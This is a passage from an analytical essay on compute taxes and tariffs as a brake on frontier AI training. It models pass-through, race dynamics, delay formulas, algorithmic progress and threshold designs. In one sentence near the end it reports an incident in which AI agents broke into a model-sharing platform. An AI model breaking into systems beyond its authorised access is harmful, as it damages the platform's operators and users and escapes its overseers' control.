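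A general compute tax applies to training as well as inference, and a lab that already charges its most profitable price can't recover the tax on training by raising that price. The next table combines the earlier one-lab and three-lab examples with the training model, with a set to 0.5. The tax is 20% on all compute and raises the price labs pay for compute by the full 20%.

| What happens to the price of tokens | Earnings before training costs | Training compute left |
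|---|---|---|
| A single lab leaves its price at $6.00 | Fall by 10% | 56% |
| The same lab charges $6.20, its most profitable price | Fall by just under 10% | 57% |
| Three labs raise their prices by 20%, and customers spend as much as before | No change | 69% |

The single lab passes on half of its extra inference costs but hardly gains, because it loses customers by doing so. The three labs pass on all of theirs, which weakens the brake on their training. But they still cut their training compute by 31%, because each chip-hour of training costs 20% more. The critics are right that labs may be able to protect their profits from a tax on inference, but that doesn't mean a tax on all compute would leave training unchanged.

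The critics have a better case if a lab is short of cash. Suppose customers gave the lab in the 16-unit example an extra $4 billion, enough to cover the tax on a run of the original size. A lab that weighed costs and payoffs would still cut the run to 10.24 units and keep the money it saved, because this would leave it $0.8 billion better off than training with all 16. But a lab that had wanted a bigger run and lacked the money would spend the $4 billion on compute and train with all 16 units.

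Faivre and Cen count substitution as a success only if it reduces harm overall. A lab can respond to a tax by substituting more efficient algorithms for compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as 1% more training compute. If the danger comes from what the largest models can do, a lab that trains an equally capable model with 20% less compute lowers its tax bill but not the danger. The tax would still have slowed that lab if it could otherwise have used the better algorithm without cutting compute.

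### What big buyers did when memory became expensive

When the memory shortage of 2026 made AI hardware more expensive, large buyers spent more. Amazon raised its capital budget for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion and blamed higher memory costs, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. According to Thurrott's *Amazon Revenues Jump 20 Percent to $200.6 Billion*, the increase did not reflect expanded plans. If so, the same equipment had become 10% more expensive and Amazon still bought all of it, although its original budget would have covered only about 91%.

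Other companies did much the same. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its then $190 billion budget to more expensive memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware. Meta raised its budget range by $10 billion in April, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and cited component prices and additional data-center costs (Gerut, 2026). The combined spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plans that month, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

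This is only weak evidence that higher prices don't reduce compute purchases, partly because demand for AI was growing at the same time. In the training model, the best amount of compute depends on A ÷ p, the expected payoff divided by the price of compute, so a 25% increase in the payoff exactly cancels a 25% increase in price. A company can buy more than it did last year and still buy less than it would have without the tax. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If suppliers had passed a 25% tax on to OpenAI in full and OpenAI had kept to that budget, it would have bought 20% less compute than planned but still well over twice as much as in 2025.

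The buyers were also short of capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion would not meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. A company that can't get as many chips as it wants values the last one it gets at more than the price. In the 16-unit example, suppose suppliers could deliver only 10.24 units. The last unit would be worth $1.25 billion to the lab, so the lab would buy all 10.24 at any unit price up to that amount. A 25% tax that reached the lab in full would then have no effect on its training, though it would cost the lab $2.6 billion. The tax could reduce the lab's training only if the shortage eased or the price rose further.

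### Why a lab in a race would cut other things first

A lab gives up little profit if it doesn't shrink its training run in response to a tax. At the higher price of $1.25 billion a unit, the lab in the example would keep $12.8 billion if it cut its run to the most profitable size, 10.24 units, and $12.0 billion if it stayed at 16. Its managers would therefore keep the run at full size if they thought a smaller one would cost them more than $0.8 billion by letting a rival get ahead. They might expect to lose far more than that, because the leader could win most of the customers, attract the best researchers, or use its models to build still better ones.

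The lab would then have to find the money somewhere else. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, so the company spent about $5.6 billion on things other than training. To pay a 25% tax on its training without training less, it would have had to cut that other spending by about 18%. Some of that other spending went to inference compute, which a general tax would also make more expensive. Today Anthropic could use the money from its IPO instead.

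Big technology companies have already been cutting other spending while they spend more on AI. Meta said in April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce (Chapman (2026), *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*). The layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making", according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2026). In November Google extended voluntary buyouts to staff in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland while its parent company looked for savings (Mion (2026), *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries*). Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, fell from $18.2 billion to negative $7.6 billion in a year.

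These cases suggest that companies of this size could cut plenty of other spending before they touch their plans for compute. They don't prove that a tax would have the same effect, because companies often lay people off for several reasons at once and may prefer to tell investors that the savings will pay for AI.

A race works differently when every competitor pays the same tax. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined compute. Economists call this a Tullock contest. Compute costs $1 billion a unit before a 25% tax, and the labs bear the whole tax.

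| | No tax | Both labs pay | Only the first lab pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lab's compute | 25 units | 20 units | 19.8 units |
| Second lab's compute | 25 units | 20 units | 24.7 units |
| First lab's chance of winning | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| First lab's expected profit | $25 billion | $25 billion | $19.8 billion |

When both labs pay the tax, each still spends $25 billion but gets 20% less compute. Neither falls behind or loses any expected profit, because most of each lab's spending only canceled out the other's. When only one lab pays, it loses a fifth of its expected profit, and the two labs' combined compute falls by only 11%. A lab might therefore fight hard against a tax that only it pays but object much less to one that both pay.

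The 20% cut also holds in other contests where only relative compute matters. A tax that both labs pay leaves each dollar with the same competitive effect as before, so the labs have no reason to change their spending, and the compute they buy falls in inverse proportion to its price. The 80% in the fixed-budget column can therefore also describe labs without a fixed budget.

The result fails if labs are aiming for an absolute target. Suppose both labs believed that a run of 25 units would produce a system able to do most of their research, and that anything smaller would be nearly worthless. Each would pay $31.25 billion for the full 25 units, and the tax would slow them only if it made the run unaffordable or not worth the money. A shared tax also requires that authorities be able to collect it from every serious competitor. Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has warned that heavy taxation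 could push American AI development overseas, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). If American labs paid the tax and Chinese labs didn't, the outcome would be closer to the last column of the table.

### Which uses of compute would go first?

A general compute tax applies to much more than the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest goes to other work, such as recommending videos, screening payments for fraud and running smaller companies' models.

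If the price of a chip-hour rises from $4 to $5, people stop using chips for anything worth less than $5 an hour to them. A shop that gets $4.30 of value per chip-hour from rewriting its product descriptions will stop, while a software company that gets $9 from its coding assistant will carry on. The first uses to go are therefore the ones people are willing to pay least for, which are not necessarily the least useful. A university's weather model could be among them even if it is worth a great deal to farmers, because the farmers don't pay the university's computing bill.

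A lab that can get all the chips it wants keeps enlarging a training run until the last chip-hour is barely worth its price, so a higher price gives it a reason to trim even a very valuable run. How much it trims depends on how quickly the value of additional compute falls as the run gets bigger. The high total value labs expect from their largest runs doesn't by itself mean they would cut those runs last.

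Suppose a tax eventually leaves the world with 10% less AI compute than it would otherwise have had. The largest runs use 5% of all compute (an invented figure), and the demand elasticity for everything else is 1.3. If labs in a race have an elasticity of only 0.3, their largest runs shrink by about 2.5% while other uses shrink by a little over 10%. If the labs weigh payoffs with an a of 0.5, their elasticity is 2, and their largest runs shrink by about 15%, more than any other use. A general tax is therefore a poor brake on the largest runs if the labs' elasticity is 0.3, but quite a good one if it is 2.

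The first case seems more likely at present, given how big companies responded to the cost of memory and how much other spending they can cut. Smaller training jobs, such as fine-tuning, have less protection. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on every form of training could lead companies to use finished models without training them further. A law firm might then drop a training job costing a few thousand dollars while a lab went ahead with one costing billions.

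Something similar could happen inside each lab. Labs use most of their research compute to test ideas in smaller experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models a lab releases, accounted for a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next run. A lab that had to economize could start by reducing this waste, which would hardly slow its research.

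After that, the lab would have to run fewer experiments. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 of them for its final run. If the price rises 25% and its budget stays fixed, it can buy only 80 units. It can keep all 10 for the final run and reduce its experiments from 90 units to 70, a cut of 22%. An outsider who tracked only the size of the largest runs would see no effect from the tax. But the lab would test fewer ideas, so the model after next would probably be weaker or arrive later than without the tax.

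## How long would a given tax rate delay the largest runs?

Most compute taxes now under discussion would delay the largest training runs by days or weeks. The compute used in those runs grows so fast that a lab soon makes up what it lost to the tax.

Suppose a lab's largest run normally grows fourfold each year, which means it doubles every six months. A tax that halves the compute the lab can buy costs it one doubling, so the lab reaches any given size of run six months late. The general formula is:

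**delay in years = ln(1 ÷ k) ÷ ln(g)**

Here k is the share of compute left after the tax, g is the yearly growth factor, and ln is the natural logarithm. The delay t is the time growth takes to make up for the cut, which happens when k × g^t = 1.

If a lab has a fixed budget and bears the whole tax, k is 1 ÷ (1 + the tax rate). A 25% tax leaves 80% of the compute, and a 100% tax leaves half. A 900% tax makes compute ten times as expensive and leaves a tenth. If compute grows fourfold a year, these taxes delay the largest runs by about 2, 6 and 20 months.

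### Why faster growth means a shorter delay

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold, it doubles every 5.2 months. Most of the growth comes from spending, since the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Better chips contribute less. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. A 49% tax would therefore return the price of compute to its level a year earlier, but it would delay the largest runs by only about three months, because budgets are growing too.

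The table uses the same assumptions as before, a fixed budget and a tax that reaches the lab in full.

| Yearly growth in the largest runs | 25% tax | 100% tax | 900% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× (high end of the range) | 1.5 months | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 5× (central estimate) | 1.7 months | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 4× (low end of the range) | 1.9 months | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 3.6× (runs stop getting longer) | 2.1 months | 6.5 months | 22 months |
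| 2.5× (labs grow only as fast as chip output) | 2.9 months | 9.1 months | 30 months |

The last two rows describe ways that growth could slow. Labs have been training for longer as well as on more chips. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, a limit that labs may reach around 2027. If training times stopped growing and nothing made up the difference, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4).

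The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Labs' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's total, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. A 100% tax would then delay the largest runs by nine months instead of five. But if chip production limited labs' growth, chipmakers would also have more scarcity rent to absorb the tax, so k might stay close to 100% and the delay close to zero.

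How the lab responds matters at least as much as the growth rate. With fivefold growth, a 25% tax delays a fixed-budget lab by 1.7 months. If only a third of the tax reaches the lab, the delay shrinks to about 18 days. If the full tax reaches it, a lab in a race with the elasticity of 0.3 from the earlier example would be delayed by about 15 days, and a lab with an elasticity of 2 by more than three months.

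The taxes legislators have written are far smaller than 25%. Even if cloud providers passed on all of Virginia's electricity tax, it would add less than 1% to the rent on an H100 and delay the largest runs by less than three days at a fixed budget. A 2% tax on data-center receipts would delay them by four or five days.

### Why a constant rate works only once

Suppose a lab plans training runs of 1, 4 and 16 units of compute in January of three successive years. A constant 100% tax cuts them to 0.5, 2 and 8 units. The lab reaches each planned size six months late, in July, but the wait between one size and the next is still twelve months. Compute costs twice its untaxed price in all three years, so the runs still quadruple in size each year.

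To slow the growth itself, the government would have to keep raising the rate. Halving the growth factor from 5 to 2.5 means that the tax must halve the lab's compute again every year. With a fixed budget, one plus the tax rate has to double annually, so the rate would be 100% after one year, 300% after two, 700% after three and 1,500% after four. (The same schedule halves any growth factor, whether it starts at 5 or 4.)

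Under that schedule, the largest runs would still double every nine months. They would fall another 5.2 months behind the untaxed trend each year, and after three years they would be more than 15 months late. Stopping growth would take a tax of 400% after one year and 2,400% after two. Much lower rates would slow labs with an elasticity of 2. Halving their growth factor would take a tax of 41% after one year, 100% after two and 183% after three.

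None of the bills in Congress has a schedule like this. Casar's token tax has a rising rate, but it starts at 2% and depends on unemployment. A schedule announced in advance would give labs a reason to start a large run before the next increase, so some runs might happen sooner than they would without the tax.

### Getting the same capability from a smaller run

So far, this section has discussed how long a tax would delay training runs of a given size. People worried about what AI models can do would care more about when a given capability arrives, and labs can reach that capability with less compute by finding better algorithms.

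Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. AI tests become too easy within a few years, so few models from different years have been given the same ones. The paper therefore uses a statistical model to place tests and AI models on a single scale, then compares the models' capabilities with the compute used to train them.

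If labs' compute grows fourfold a year and their algorithms improve sixfold, their "effective compute" grows 24-fold. The same formula then gives a delay in effective compute of 2.6 months for a 100% tax. With Epoch AI's figure of fivefold compute growth, the delay is 2.4 months for a 100% tax, 24 days for a 25% tax, and only about eight months even for a 900% tax. The tax still delays the largest run by as much as before, but improved algorithms make up for part of the missing compute.

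The sixfold figure is uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the standard earlier estimate as about threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023, but finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay from a 100% tax would be about three months with a threefold gain and one and a half to two months with a 16-fold to 60-fold gain. MIRI's figures come from the models that reached each capability with the least compute, so they may reflect how quickly followers catch up more than progress at the labs with the largest runs.

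Multiplying the two growth factors also assumes that a smaller run benefits from a new algorithm as much as a larger one. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help more as runs get larger. In an example with made-up numbers, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit rises smoothly between those sizes, halving a run loses about 7% of the efficiency gain along with half the compute. One such algorithm would lengthen the delay caused by a 100% tax by about a tenth, and several would lengthen it further.

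### What Anthropic disclosed in December

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a lab's models took to train, but Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. By comparison, the largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26.

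*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports remarks by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that some models took far less than 10^26 FLOPs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure also covers the later stages of training. A reply there adds that saying "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more.

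McCandlish said that outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. If their estimates for Claude were too high, Claude's algorithms were more efficient than they seemed, and the sixfold figure may be too low. A tax would then delay the largest runs by even less than calculated above. But Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not apply to them.

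McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. But Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that a tax could slow progress on algorithms as well as delay larger runs.

### Would the tax slow the algorithms too?

Researchers need compute to test which of their ideas work, a point that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes about proposals to restrict compute. How much a tax would slow this testing depends on how large the experiments have to be. It would hardly hold back an idea that a researcher can test on eight chips.

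Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for the relationship, taken from Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If a 100% tax halves a lab's research compute and its staff stays the same, software progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or 73% of its former pace, so a sixfold yearly gain becomes 3.7-fold. By this equation, the delay grows even if the tax stays constant. The lab would be about four months behind its no-tax schedule after one year, instead of 2.4 months, and more than seven months behind after three years.

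The gap probably wouldn't widen forever. New ideas tend to get harder to find, and a lab that has fallen behind still has some of the easier ones left to discover. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete, measured in human working time. In their model, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If that is right, a tax that halves all of a lab's compute eventually sets its capabilities back by one doubling of compute, which takes 5.2 months at the current pace. Better algorithms would therefore cut the delay to under three months only if the tax didn't slow algorithmic progress.

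Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out the possibility, which worries many people, that AI could keep improving its own software faster and faster without more chips. Tadepalli's article, which bears on how likely this is, responds to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider restricting research compute.

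That argument relies on Anthropic's incentives to estimate how much compute the company added, and outsiders can't easily check that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But the conclusion about a tax may not depend on who is right, because AI systems that do research also need chips. If AI did all the research labor, halving a lab's compute would halve both inputs in the equation, and software progress would slow by half instead of by 27%.

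### How much of a lab's spending is compute?

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. Compute made up about 56% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, if it took the same share of revenue throughout that period as it did in the third quarter.

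At that share, a 25% tax on compute raises a lab's total costs by 14%, which it might cover by cutting other spending. A 100% tax raises them by 56%, which is more than the lab spends on everything else, so it would have to raise more money from investors or customers, or buy less compute.

Only a small part of that compute goes to the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research, which includes training. The share for research was higher in 2024, and most of that year's research compute went to experiments.

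A lab could therefore protect its final run from a fairly heavy tax. In the earlier example, a lab had 100 units of research compute and used 10 for its final run. A 100% tax leaves it with 50 units. If it keeps all 10 for the final run, its experiments shrink from 90 units to 40, a cut of 56%. The delay formula gives zero for that run, since its size hasn't changed. But by Tadepalli's equation, software progress slows to 69% of its former pace, and the yearly gain falls from sixfold to 3.5-fold, which would hold back later models.

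### How much building would a 25% tariff displace?

The calculations so far start from assumptions about how labs respond. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, instead starts from planned investment in American data centers. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-center spending, and CCIA assumes that the United States imports 80% of it. A 25% tariff on chips and servers would therefore equal 15.6% of the cost of a data center (78% × 80% × 25%).

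CCIA then divides the planned building into three groups and assumes that the tariff would displace a different share of each.

| Who is building | Share of planned spending | Share of the group displaced | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers that pay from their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and AI clouds that borrow, such as CoreWeave | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies, including those that could easily build abroad | 10% | 20% | 2% |
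| All | 100% | | 20% |

A 15.6% tax that displaces 20% of construction implies an elasticity of about 1.3. The elasticity is 0.6 for the hyperscalers and 2.6 for the companies that borrow. CCIA explains that the borrowers' investors typically expect to earn 11% to 19% a year, and that the tariff would use up roughly the whole cushion on a typical project.

CCIA chose the shares of building that a tariff would displace by judgment, so the elasticity of 1.3 doesn't measure how companies have responded to past taxes. Its estimate for a 10% tariff implies an elasticity of 1.6 instead, because a 6.2% tax displaces about 10% of the building in that case.

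The estimate also relies on CCIA's assumption of nearly full pass-through. If suppliers absorbed half the tariff, the tax on construction would be 7.8%, and at the same elasticity it would displace 10% of the building. Not all of the displaced building would be lost, because CCIA counts data centers that open after 2030 or move abroad, where a lab could still train its largest model.

In October, CCIA doubled its estimate of the investment at risk over five years from $450 billion to $900 billion, mainly because companies were planning to build much more. If the tariff would still displace 20% of investment, total planned investment had risen from $2.25 trillion to about $4.5 trillion in four months, though the second figure covers a period that starts a year later. On that assumption, the tariff would remove about $900 billion of planned investment, far less than the roughly $2.25 trillion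 companies had just added.

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimates an even larger response. ITIF assumes that a 25% tariff would raise the price of computing and communications equipment by 22.6%, after subtracting the average tariff already in place. Multiplying this by an elasticity of 1.15 gives a 26% fall in purchases. A study it cites puts the elasticity at 1.3, but ITIF uses a lower figure because businesses cut back a little less than consumers do.

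The 22.6% is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the chip were the entire product. If chips make up half the price of a server, a tariff on chips alone adds half as much to that price as the same tariff on the whole server would. ITIF also applies the 26% to only $48.1 billion of chip imports in 2025, which excludes chips that arrive inside servers. Its model fits American electronics purchases in general better than AI data centers.

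The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates how much a tariff would add to costs, but not how much less companies would build. Its paper *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* calculates that 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centers goes to chips, and that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.44 trillion, or 53%, to a $2.7 trillion buildout. Scaled to a 25% tariff, the increase would be about 13%, close to CCIA's 15.6%. But CSIS also says the United States imports only 60% of the chips it uses. A 100% tariff on only those chips would add about $870 billion, or 32%, unless it also applied to the rest of each server's value.

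CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, an earlier commentary, describes extra costs of $75 billion to $100 billion as "equivalent to 15–20 fewer hyperscale facilities". That range appears to be the extra cost divided by about $5 billion per facility, and it isn't a forecast that companies would build that many fewer. According to the commentary, the largest companies might absorb higher costs in the short term, but smaller labs could not.

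All three organizations oppose the tariff, which gives them a reason to make the damage look large. CCIA represents technology companies, many of which would pay the tariff or buy from companies that do. It also funded the CSIS brief, which recommends exempting chips for American data centers for five years. ITIF describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, but its recommendations would help the same industry. It wants the government to remove all chip tariffs, extend a 35% tax credit to chip designers and, if the tariffs stay, give relief to companies building AI data centers.

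Even CCIA's estimate implies a short delay. If the largest runs lost 20% of their compute, fivefold annual growth would make up the loss in 1.7 months. A lab inside a hyperscaler would be delayed about 24 days if it lost 10% of its compute, while an independent lab would be delayed almost four months if its cloud provider canceled 40% of its construction.

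## Which tax designs would reach the largest training runs?

A tax on training alone would slow the largest runs more than a general chip tax at the same rate, and it could work even during a chip shortage. But it would be harder to collect, because tax authorities would have to tell training apart from inference, and a lab can move a training run abroad more easily than most of its other work. A cap on training, with permits that labs could trade, would have the same weaknesses but would make the amount of training more predictable.

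### Who uses the world's AI compute?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs had at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 at peak speed.

| Lab | H100 equivalents | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | The power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts |
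| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and the size of one Amazon campus |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its two main data centers and some smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | A little under half of Google's 4 million | A guess at how Google divides its chips |
| Meta's AI lab | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates from mid-2025 |

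About 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of this compute and the Google and Meta labs had about 15%, leaving 55% to 65% for everyone else. These figures are more tentative than most of Epoch AI's data, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips to recommend videos and posts.

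If a general chip tax collected $100 billion from users in proportion to their compute, users outside the five labs would pay $55 billion to $65 billion. Hardly any of the rest would come from the largest training runs. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large runs might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, 16 million H100s could repeat the 5 × 10^26 operations of the Grok 4 run in less than a day, so that run would account for about $250 million of the $100 billion.

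The labs' share has probably grown since then. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, while the world total has been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the total and both grew at OpenAI's rate, their share would reach 40% after about two and a half years.

### Taxing training and leaving inference alone

A uniform tax on compute doesn't reduce training while the number of chips is fixed and the tax comes out of scarcity rent. But if the tax applies only to training, it can reduce training because chip owners can switch their chips to untaxed uses.

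Suppose cloud providers have 100 million chip-hours to rent each month and can't add more. At $4 an hour, labs rent 40 million for training and other customers rent 60 million for inference. Each group rents 10 million fewer hours for every $1 that its price rises.

Now the government charges $1 for each hour of training. If providers kept the rent at $4, training would cost $5 an hour, and labs would give up 10 million hours that nobody else would rent at $4. Providers therefore cut the rent to $3.50. At that price, inference customers rent 5 million more hours. Labs pay $4.50 including the tax and rent 5 million fewer.

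| | No tax | $1 on every chip-hour | $1 on training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs pay for an hour of training | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Customers pay for an hour of inference | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| Providers keep per hour | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Training | 40 million hours | 40 million hours | 35 million hours |
| Inference | 60 million hours | 60 million hours | 65 million hours |
| Government collects | $0 | $100 million | $35 million |

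Training falls by 12.5% with no change in the number of chips. Providers lose 50 cents on every hour they rent out, including the untaxed hours, so they lose $50 million while the government collects only $35 million. Inference customers gain about $31 million from the lower price.

The narrower the tax, the more of it reaches the lab. If the number of chips is fixed and every use has the same elasticity, the pass-through rate equals the share of compute that the tax leaves out. A tax on all compute has a pass-through rate of zero, while a tax on runs that use 5% of compute has a rate of 95%. (In the example it is 50% and not 60%, because inference customers respond less to price, in percentage terms, than the labs do.)

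Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to make the same kind of shift without a tax. In their illustration, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. A lab with a fixed research budget would cut its research compute that much only if it bore the full cost of a tax of about 230%.

### A tax that starts at 10^26 operations

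A tax on all training would also apply to a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts. To spare small users, a government could tax only runs above a threshold such as 10^26 operations. A run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost roughly $160 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 per chip-hour.

The law could tax only the operations above the threshold, or the whole run once the lab crosses it. The table uses the earlier training model with a 100% tax and *a* = 0.5, and assumes that the whole tax reaches the lab. Sizes are in units of 10^26 operations.

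| Run the lab would choose with no tax | Tax on the excess only | Tax on the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |

If the tax applies only to operations above the threshold, a lab planning a very large run cuts it as much as it would with no exemption, because each additional operation still costs twice as much. A tax on the whole run does more to slow labs planning runs above the threshold but well short of the largest. Going slightly over the threshold would add $160 million to a lab's tax bill, so even a lab that wanted a run ten times that size would do better to stay at the threshold. A lab slightly over would also have a strong reason to hide a few operations. Faivre and Cen warn that limits based on training compute are brittle for this reason, and that companies would restructure to stay under them.

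The bigger problem is that a threshold of 10^26 may be too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that, so Anthropic would have owed nothing on them. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish thinks that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models. He said that because of reliance on it, regulation had already failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models.

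Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. Both thresholds are for safety rules, but anyone designing a tax would face the same choice. A run of 10^25 operations costs only about $16 million on H100s, so a tax that started there would need an exemption for smaller companies and universities.

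A fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. To keep taxing the same capability, a government would have to lower the threshold just as quickly. It would also have to monitor much smaller clusters of chips, since about 3,200 H100s can do 10^25 operations in 90 days. backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous models may soon need less compute than anyone monitors.

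### Splitting a run, or learning from another model

A lab that wanted to train with 1.8 × 10^26 operations could stop halfway, call the result a finished model, and start a second run from it. Neither run would cross the threshold. To prevent this, the law could count all the operations behind a model, including those used to train earlier versions. Irwin and colleagues note that the European Commission's research center has studied how to measure this cumulative compute.

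A cumulative count is hard to apply when several companies work on the same model. If a law firm downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $500 on fine-tuning it, the firm shouldn't owe tax on the original run. But if each company counts only its own operations, a lab could divide the work among several companies. Faivre and Cen expect some AI firms to split up this way. The count would have to cover whole corporate groups, and perhaps partners that had agreed in advance to share a model.

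Labs could also move work between stages of training. They first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. A tax on pretraining alone would also miss reinforcement learning, and labs would respond by doing more of it. A large part of reinforcement learning consists of the model writing out its attempts, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers.

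Inference can replace some training, because a weaker model can often match a stronger one by reasoning for longer. Suppose a lab plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that costs $320 million. It could get equally good answers from a model trained with half as many operations, but the longer reasoning would add $200 million to its inference costs. Without a tax, the smaller run saves only $160 million, so the lab trains the larger model. A 100% tax on operations above 10^26 raises the saving to $320 million, so the lab switches. Its largest run is half as big, but the government collects nothing, the lab uses more compute in total, and its customers get an equally capable system.

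Another way to avoid a large run is distillation, which means training a model on text that a stronger model wrote. Competitors could use small untaxed runs to get much of the benefit of a lab's large taxed one. Counting the operations that produced the text would make little difference, because a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, which is 0.2% of the threshold. Counting the stronger model's own training would put the distilled model over the threshold, but it would do the same to any small model trained on a chatbot's answers.

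### Who would count the operations?

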